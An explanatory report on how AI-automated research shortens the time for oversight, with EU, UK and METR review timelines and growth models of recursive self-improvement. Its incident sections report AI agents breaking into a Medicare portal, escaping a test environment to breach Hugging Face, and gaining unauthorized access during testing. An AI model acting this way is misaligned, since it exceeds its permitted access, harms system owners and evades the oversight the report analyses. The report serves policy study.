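# How AI involvement in developing AI systems affects the time available for oversight

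## What it means for AI to help build AI, and why oversight needs time

AI companies use their own models to help build their next ones. These existing models write code, run experiments, prepare training data and check some of the results. AI research automation is the share of AI model design, training and testing that AI systems do. A successor model is a newer model that an existing AI system helps design, train or test.

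Oversight is the ability of people inside or outside a company to see what it is developing, judge the risks, and stop or change the work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), written after a workshop with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society, describes two concerns. The first is that people understand and control less of the research as AI does more of it. The second is that faster research leaves people less time to notice a new capability and respond. Whether they have enough time depends on how fast AI-assisted development moves and how long companies, auditors and governments take to develop ways to oversee it.

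### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. To develop one, researchers first decide which ideas to test, such as a new way to filter data or a cheaper training method, and how much compute, or processing power, to give each one. Engineers write the code and gather or generate the data. The team then runs experiments, mostly at small scale, and uses the results to develop the next ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes research as this kind of loop of ideas, design, execution and analysis.

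The ideas that survive go into a large training run. The company first trains the model to predict text from an enormous collection, then trains it further on examples, feedback and practice tasks so that it follows instructions and solves problems. Staff watch for crashes and instabilities throughout. This two-phase description is simplified. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, instead sorts more than sixty research tasks into six categories, partly because jobs such as writing experiment code occur in every phase.

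After training a model, a company tests what it can do and how it behaves. The company's staff then start using the model, often before the public hears of it, and release comes last. This order matters because a model in internal use can already be speeding up work on its successor while people outside the company have no access to it.

AI now contributes to most of these steps, though very unevenly, and it does the most in coding. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers also increasingly use AI to write tests and check code, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). AI helps produce training data as well. At a workshop that Toner and colleagues report on, one company employee described using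 internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for future models. Claude has also helped keep training running. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and in about two hours Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging flag.

AI contributes least to choosing what to work on. To test this, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the suggestions and preferred Claude Mythos Preview's to the human's choice 64% of the time. The choice of moments favored the models, since the human had chosen badly each time. At 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the judge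 preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

### From assistance to building a successor

AI involvement in building AI can be divided into three stages. In the first, a person does the work and asks a model for help, such as a snippet of code or a second opinion. In the second, a person delegates a goal to an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer over many steps), which works towards it for hours, and the person judges the result. In the third, AI builds its successor without human direction, including deciding what to try and whether it worked. This third stage is the full form of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better successors, which in turn build better ones.

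Epoch AI's taxonomy uses a finer scale, rating each research task from 0 (AI is not used) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement). Ratings of 1 and 2 correspond roughly to assistance, while 3 ("collaborates") and 4 ("leads") correspond to delegated work. A 5 on a single task would not amount to the third stage, because building a successor means doing every necessary task, including choosing the direction.

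On this scale, Anthropic is well into delegation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites the company's report that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. When AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the work.

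An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 suggests how much AI research can be delegated to AI. The company asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

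No AI system has reached the third stage. The closest outside look is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data and interviewed staff. According to a summary on the website Globaia, the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI was not yet making major advances on its own in the most important parts of model training, though researchers spoke of "signs of life".

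In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and had the papers' own authors grade the output. The agents managed all the engineering without help but fell short on the research. Two papers is a small sample, but the split between execution and judgement matches what Anthropic reports about its own work.

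One reason for the split may be that AI is poor at judging its own results. Schlak (2026) interviewed the computer scientist Zitong Yang for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* shortly before Yang joined OpenAI. Yang called verification the real gap on the way to autonomous systems. A system that cannot tell a good change from a bad one may get stuck after its first round of self-improvement.

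### Good's argument

The idea that a machine might design its own successor is much older than these systems. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described it in the report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once a machine is good enough, "it can be put to work designing an even better machine", and an "explosion" follows.

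The better-known version came six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

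The step from designing machines to designing better machines is hard to fault, given the definition, but an "explosion" also requires that each round be quick and that the gains not shrink from one round to the next. Even a brilliant designer has to wait for experiments to finish and for a new model to train. Two computer scientists at the University of Galway, writing in Stuff, note that improvement cycles still take months or years because people approve each one and training takes a long time. Models of growth can be used to study whether more AI labour would shorten the cycles or run into some other bottleneck. "Intelligence explosion" now means a hypothesised acceleration in which the loop compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

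Problems for oversight can begin well before a machine outdoes everyone at everything, which Good also took as his starting point. If delegating coding and experiments to AI only doubles the pace of development, a law that would otherwise have arrived in time may arrive late.

### Layers of oversight

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is their term for the difference between the oversight the work needs and what it gets. Some of the people who provide oversight are closer to the work than others.

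The layer of oversight closest to the work is review inside the company, where an engineer reads a proposed code change, a researcher checks how an agent ran an experiment, or an automated monitor flags something odd. At the next layer, the company weighs the risks and decides whether to keep training a model, let staff use it or release it, and with which safeguards. The layer furthest from the work is outside control by auditors, who inspect a company's claims, and governments, which can compel disclosure or forbid an activity.

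The layers depend on each other. Executives judge risk partly from what reviewers find, and auditors rely heavily on what executives let them see. METR's work at Anthropic shows how the upper two layers interact. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a level of capability or acceleration at which a company has said it will act. Outsiders with good access could therefore publicly question a company's reading of its own rules, but they did so on November 5, nearly four months after the date of the models. In the assessment of acceleration that it published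 the same day, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Rules can also take effect too late. Bodkin and colleagues observe that requirements tied to public release do not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and internal use is where a model helps to build its successor.

The layers also change at different speeds. A company can change its review procedure in weeks. Outside control needs institutions, and Chan and colleagues warn that these may not speed up alongside AI.

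### The arithmetic of time

Suppose that a dangerous capability lies *D* months away at the old pace of progress. Let *s* be the acceleration factor, the current pace of AI progress divided by the pace in a stated earlier period. The capability then arrives in *D/s* months. Let *L* be the lead time of the oversight that the capability calls for, counted from the decision to build it until it works. If the decision falls today, the time margin is

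**time margin = *D/s* − *L***

A positive margin means that the oversight is ready first. A negative one means that the capability arrives first, by that many months. Take *D* = 48 and *L* = 30, figures chosen only for illustration:

| Acceleration factor *s* | Months until the capability arrives (*D/s*) | Time margin in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 18 |
| 1.6 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | −6 |
| 3 | 16 | −14 |

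The margin reaches zero at *s* = *D/L*, which is 1.6 here. Raising *s* from 1 to 2 cuts the margin by 24 months, while raising it from 2 to 3 cuts only 8 more. For comparison, Globaia reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about 2, and that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. In this example, a value of 1.3 gives a margin of about 7 months, and a value of 3 gives −14 months.

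Delay has the same effect as a longer lead time. A government in the example could gather evidence for 18 months before committing and still finish on time at the old pace, but for only 2 months at *s* = 1.5.

The formula treats *s* as constant, but *s* may change. Suppose progress keeps to the old pace for a year and then triples. At the end of that year, the remaining progress would take 36 months at the old pace, and the oversight needs another 18 months to build. A planner who assumes that the pace won't change therefore expects a margin of 18 months. At the tripled pace, the remaining progress takes 12 months, so the oversight is 6 months late.

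*D* and *L* are also uncertain. If *D* could be anywhere from 36 to 72 months, the margin at *s* = 2 is between −12 and 6 months, not counting any overrun in the building project. Averaging hides this uncertainty. With even odds of *s* = 1 and *s* = 3, the average margin in the original example is 2 months, which looks barely safe, but the oversight is ready either 18 months early or 14 months late.

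The quantities also affect one another. Chan and colleagues suggest that automation could free researchers' time for oversight and speed up the development of automated oversight tools, which would shorten some lead times, most plausibly those inside companies. They also expect faster research to produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to review. In addition, a single *s* covers all of AI progress, whereas METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks. A company that improves its models twice as fast on such tasks is not necessarily approaching every dangerous capability twice as fast.

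For oversight, a capability arrives when a model that has it first runs inside a company. If staff use the model for four months before its release, a rule that applies only from the release date comes four months late, even if the margin measured to that date is zero.

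## How long institutions take to build oversight

The lead time *L* in the formula covers several jobs. Somebody has to notice a problem, legislators have to agree on a rule, and experts have to turn the rule into technical standards that an auditor can check a company against. An agency has to hire qualified staff, get them access to the models, and act on what they find. Some of these jobs can be done at the same time, so *L* is usually shorter than the total time they take. But one late job can still delay the others, as happened in the European Union.

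### Why oversight starts late

*L* counts from the decision to build something, and that decision tends to come late. The British scholar David Collingridge described one long-standing reason in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can steer it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies have invested in the technology and people rely on it, so changing course is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy now call this Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge expected many forecasts to be wrong even if forecasting improved, so he recommended decisions that are easy to reverse.

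Faster AI progress probably makes the dilemma worse. Some evidence of harm appears only after people have lived with a technology for a while, and that takes about as long whether models improve slowly or quickly. If models improve twice as fast, a government that waits for the same amount of evidence will be dealing with much more capable models when the evidence arrives.

The "pacing problem" is the complaint that technology changes faster than law. Gary Marchant and colleagues used the phrase as the subtitle of a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. The problem would remain even if a government knew exactly what to do, because passing a law takes time. One critic of the UK government's approach told PoliticsHome that an AI law would take "a year or longer", and that ChatGPT had gone from niche research to mass adoption in a similar period.

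Building oversight takes longer still if the first law misses something. In a UK parliamentary debate in December 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), an MP complained that the Online Safety Act 2023 had left out deepfake pornography and that Parliament was only now dealing with it, in another bill. Slow lawmaking alone doesn't explain the omission, since deepfake pornography was already several years old in 2023, but correcting it meant legislating a second time.

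### Noticing a problem

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts emails and text messages later released in parliament in chronological order, which shows how the time was spent.

An OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12, up to 54 days later, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the message in a daily check about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute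 learned of the breach nine days after the email. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22, twelve days after the email.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose a breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Roughly 92 days passed between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it, and OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice the breach. A legal duty to report within three days of discovery would have cut the delay by about 26 days, but would not have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner.

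Anthropic was also slow to notice three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during testing. According to a letter to the company from US Rep. Casar's office, which cites Anthropic's own account, the first of them happened in April 2026, and the company took about three months to notice it. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic started going back through its test transcripts. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure can help another notice the same problem sooner.

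Safeguard failures can last even longer. In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with filters to block help with biological weapons. The filters did not run on contractor chats until April 2026, eleven months later, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Governments depend heavily on companies to learn about problems with AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

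### Agreeing on a rule: the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the EU published the final text in July 2024, almost 39 months later. The Act entered into force that August, but its duties apply in stages.

The original proposal for the EU's AI Act sorted AI systems by the risk of what people use them for, such as screening job applicants. Member states and the European Parliament made several changes, including adding a chapter on general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini and the models behind ChatGPT, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The original proposal therefore lacked the part of the law that matters most for AI research automation.

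The Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and member states gave final approval on June 29, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Cooley reports that the amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the rules for high-risk uses would otherwise have started to apply. The table gives the months from the 2021 proposal to each current date.

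| Rules | Date in the 2024 text | Date after the 2026 amendments | Months from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | Feb 2, 2025 | unchanged | 45 |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | Aug 2, 2025 | unchanged | 51 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | Aug 2, 2026 | unchanged | 63 |
| A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | none | Dec 2, 2026 | 67 |
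| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Aug 2, 2026 | Dec 2, 2027 | 79 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Aug 2, 2027 | Aug 2, 2028 | 87 |

The amendments delayed the two sets of high-risk rules by 16 and 12 months but did not change the dates for general-purpose models, so the relevant lead time for frontier companies is about 63 months from proposal to enforcement. A law proposed in December 2026 on the same schedule would become enforceable in about March 2032.

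If developers work at *s* times their old pace while an institution spends *L* months building oversight, they make as much progress in that time as they would have made in *s* × *L* months at the old pace. If *s* stayed at 2, they would make ten and a half years' worth of progress in the 63 months.

The 63 months include a deliberate one-year grace period between the duties taking effect and their enforcement, and the negotiators were also settling rules for policing, schools and product safety, so the total should not be treated as the normal speed of lawmaking. A narrow law on frontier models might take less time. The amendments passed in eight months, although moving a deadline is easier than agreeing on what companies must do by it.

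### Writing the standards

A law may require a company to manage its risks without specifying what counts as an adequate test. In the EU, harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail, and a company that follows one has a legal presumption that it complies with the corresponding duty.

The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was final, so that work on the standards and the law could overlap. The bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, about 41 months after the request, and the others were still unfinished.

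Negotiators then postponed the high-risk rules so that standards and other support would be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay only gave the EU more time. Her main objection is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline does not change.

The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points companies to a Code of Practice instead, which avoids the wait for standards. But a company that follows the code does not get the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would give it, and auditors have less settled criteria for assessing the company.

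### Hiring evaluators: Brussels and London

The unit responsible for using the Commission's powers over general-purpose models had 36 people when those powers began in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their point of contact for enforcement would be, according to 高.

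The UK took these steps in a different order, hiring evaluators before it had a law for them to enforce. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in late October 2023, shortly before his government hosted an international summit on AI safety. A week after the summit, Evans, a member of Parliament, was still asking ministers when they would set it up. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had created earlier that year, so it already had some staff. By May 2024, about seven months after the announcement, it had published its first test results on language models, while the EU proposal, by then three years old, was not yet law.

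The institute's speed gave it early access to models. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organizations given Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute used the models to identify risks in advance. The EU did not gain the power to request access to a model until August 2026.

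The AI Security Institute was set up quickly, but it did not gain legal powers. A minister was asked in July 2025 whether it would get any, and replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The position had barely changed by April 2026, when a minister described the institute's role as building an evidence base and informing the government's decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute therefore depends on companies agreeing to give it access, and cannot itself stop a release if it finds something alarming.

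An institution that a government can create quickly is also easy to redirect. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that he had renamed the body the AI Security Institute to reflect its focus on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. He had announced the change at a conference ten days earlier.

Parliament has also had some trouble overseeing the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote in September that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

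Testing dangerous capabilities is itself risky, even for specialists. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and had run it without its usual safeguards.

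The British approach can have competent people examining a model within months, which is valuable if the alternative is to wait five years. But it postpones the slower work of giving them legal authority, and the government had scheduled no AI bill for the parliamentary session under way in December 2025.

### Access to models and the 113-day review

METR's review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August risk report came out on November 5, 113 days after the July 15 cut-off for the models it covered. METR's staff started work at Anthropic on August 12, 28 days after the cut-off and two days before the company published the report. They worked there for 78 days, until October 29, and the review came out a week later.

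According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. It held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. In the same 78 days, METR also produced a separate assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work, so the review alone might have been quicker.

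METR has done quicker reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered a different part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

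In one earlier cycle, a pilot report by Anthropic (2025) on the risk of sabotage by its models used evidence up to August 20, 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed on October 28, two days after Anthropic finalized the report, because METR had seen drafts. In another, in March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 within a month.

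| Report under review | Start of the count | METR's review | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | Aug 20, 2025 (last evidence) | Oct 28, 2025 | 69 |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 11, 2026 (date of the text) | Mar 12, 2026 | 29 |
| August 2026 report, misalignment | July 15, 2026 (models covered) | Oct 20, 2026 | 97 |
| August 2026 report, automated research | July 15, 2026 (models covered) | Nov 5, 2026 | 113 |

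The 29-day figure is misleadingly short because it counts from a finished text. The lighter review took 67 days from the publication of the August report, and the deeper one took 83. The comparison is rough, but the extra access and the interviews appear to have added about two weeks.

New models appeared in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the July 15 cut-off. On September 1, day 48 of the 113, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of another new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. For the evaluation, METR had ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR called the result preliminary, and Anthropic could review and edit the text.

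One company released at least two new models during a single review. A minor update may raise no new concerns, but at this pace the next model would come out before anyone could examine the last one as closely as METR examined the July models.

Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If the next report came after three months, a review that took as long as METR's, 83 days from publication, would come out little more than a week before it. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought that even the month between the report's cut-off date and its publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

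Reviewers can partly get around this by assessing a class of models instead of a single one. The 2025 pilot report argued that its conclusions would also hold for future models within a stated scope. If the argument is sound, a new release within that scope needs only a quick check, and only a model outside it needs the long review. Someone still has to recognize when a model falls outside the scope. If progress is now twice as fast as before, as METR estimates for Anthropic, 113 days bring about as much progress as 226 days used to, so a model may fall outside the scope while the review is still under way.

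### Enforcing the rules

Enforcement can start quickly once everything else is in place. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on August 24, 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, 22 days after its powers took effect. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

Asking questions is the European Commission's mildest power. On September 11 a spokesman went further, saying publicly that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to raise a recall in connection with specific incidents. A recall would require evidence about a particular model. The evaluation unit has 36 people, so gathering that evidence could take far longer than 22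 days.

### Do institutions speed up in a crisis?

One objection to these durations is that they come mostly from ordinary times. Governments sometimes do in days what they had put off for years, and a serious AI accident might push them to do so again.

In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, one peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. He said the White House had gone from no AI regulation at all to "100% control". This is one politician's account, but if it is right, the government gave very little notice of that measure.

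Australia's response to the Medicare breach shows that an incident does not always lead quickly to new legislation. The breach was the first of its kind in the country, and the government responded with a taskforce and a rapid review. But it planned to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation only in 2027, at least six months after the breach. If Parliament passes that law, someone will still have to write the detailed rules and hire people to apply them.

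The two governments were attempting different things. An order to cut off access to a model needs a leader willing to give it and a company able to comply. It does not need a technical standard, a team of evaluators, or a finding that the model is dangerous. Oversight also involves judging whether a model is safe enough to switch back on, and a government cannot quickly assemble people who can do that, even in an emergency.

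An emergency doesn't help institutions build oversight until somebody knows about it, and in the Australian case, finding out took about three months. The EU could discuss recalling models within two months of the Hugging Face incident because it had started writing the law five years earlier.

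## How AI labour can speed up the making of new models

The time margin depends on the acceleration factor *s*, and the examples above assumed a value for it. If AI labour raises *s* once and *s* then stays constant, a government that needs five years to build oversight can plan around the new pace. If every new model speeds up work on the next one, *s* keeps rising while the government is still building oversight. Economists and philosophers have used growth models to work out the conditions under which each case would occur.

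### One turn of the loop

A company might run 1,000 copies of a model as researchers in a data centre of fixed size. If the copies find a way to do the same work with half the compute, the company can run 2,000 copies in the same data centre or use the freed compute for a smarter model. Either way, more research gets done in the next round.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI enlarges the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better AI. Older technologies also have feedback loops. Engineers design new chips with software that runs on existing ones, for example, but a faster chip doesn't add engineers the way a more efficient model adds AI researchers.

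The first AI workforce could be very large, because training a frontier model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. Writing for the research nonprofit Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the compute used to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But each copy may be a poor researcher. If the first systems able to do all the work need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

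### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can speed up its own development through three feedback loops. In the software loop, it improves training methods, data and the tools around a model. In the chip-design loop, it does the research of companies that design and make AI chips, such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the chip factories. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives rough figures for each loop, assuming that AI does all the work and that regulation and other human obstacles don't slow it down.

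| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | about 50% | about 10^12-fold |
| Chip design | Fitting new technology into factories and making the chips: many months | about 65% | about 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | about 80% | about 10^5-fold with energy captured on Earth |

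The software loop is the fastest but also the least likely to keep accelerating, because doubling the number of researchers may not double the number of ideas they find, whereas twice as many robots can build about twice as many factories. The loops can reinforce each other. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip design together and 90% for all three loops.

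The software loop will probably come first, since the work is entirely virtual and AI companies already have the data and workflows to automate it. Software progress is also harder for governments to oversee than chip production, because a company can start using a better training method in an existing data centre almost immediately, while a chip factory takes years to build and is hard to hide. Eth and Davidson note that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips or setting compute thresholds for training. Rapid software progress would make such thresholds outdated, because a company could train a more dangerous model with the same compute.

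Money also connects the loops, because better models earn more revenue, which buys more compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider it self-evident that this is already happening inside AI companies, but expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Those loops need not be very slow, though. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors led to unlimited growth within six years. No real economy can grow without limit, but the result suggests that the combined loops could become very fast.

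### More labour against harder problems

A better model provides more research labour, but each improvement uses up an easy idea, so the next one takes more work. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers now running need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. The tipping point between slowing down and speeding up is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

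The standard growth model, which researchers have adapted from work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995, expresses the same idea in an equation. Let *S* be the level of software, measured by how much research work a fixed amount of compute can do, and let *R* be the research input. Then

**growth rate of *S* = *k* · *R*^λ · *S*^(−β)**

Here *k* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well researchers can work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only about 41%, because they duplicate so much of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of *S* halves the pace of a given number of researchers.

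As long as people do the research, better software doesn't add researchers, so software growth slows unless companies keep hiring. After full automation, *R* is proportional to *S*, because the same compute runs more AI researchers as software improves. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λ−β), so it rises with every improvement if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is above 1. *r* is also the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

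If λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes six months:

| *r* | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | about 17 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 | about 59 |

Five doublings make software 32 times as productive. Suppose a dangerous capability arrives at that point, and the oversight it requires takes 30 months to build. The oversight is about 13 months late at *r* = 2, just in time at *r* = 1, and 29 months early at *r* = 0.7.

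A loop that is slowing down can still be too fast for oversight if it starts out fast. Eth and Davidson also consider *r* = 0.7 with a first doubling of one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so all five take about ten months. The oversight in the example would then be 20 months late.

A lower λ weakens the effect of *r* in both directions. With *r* = 2 but λ = 0.5, the five doublings take about 22 months instead of 17. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes that any fixed λ can describe a huge AI workforce. A fixed λ implies that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. But at some point there are too few separate, useful tasks for all of them. The article still predicts that automation will produce a technological explosion, but later.

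### What *r* might be

Nobody has observed a fully automated loop, so researchers estimate *r* from years in which people did the work. If software and research input both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff at frontier companies has grown about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, so *r* is about 1.07.

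Others have applied similar methods to different kinds of software. Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, and Davidson and Houlden made an estimate for AI software based on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* covers both vision and language models.

| Estimate | Basis | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
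| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, adjusted for fixed hardware | none | 0.5–2 |

The central values lie near the tipping point, and all but one of the ranges include it, so very different futures remain possible. If the first doubling takes six months and λ = 1, Davidson and Houlden's range implies that five doublings could take anywhere from 14 months to 49 years.

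The evidence for acceleration is stronger for chip design. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) starts from historical data in which each doubling of research input produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, and estimates an *r* of about 4 after several rough adjustments. But this loop has to wait for factories, so a high *r* does not make it fast at first.

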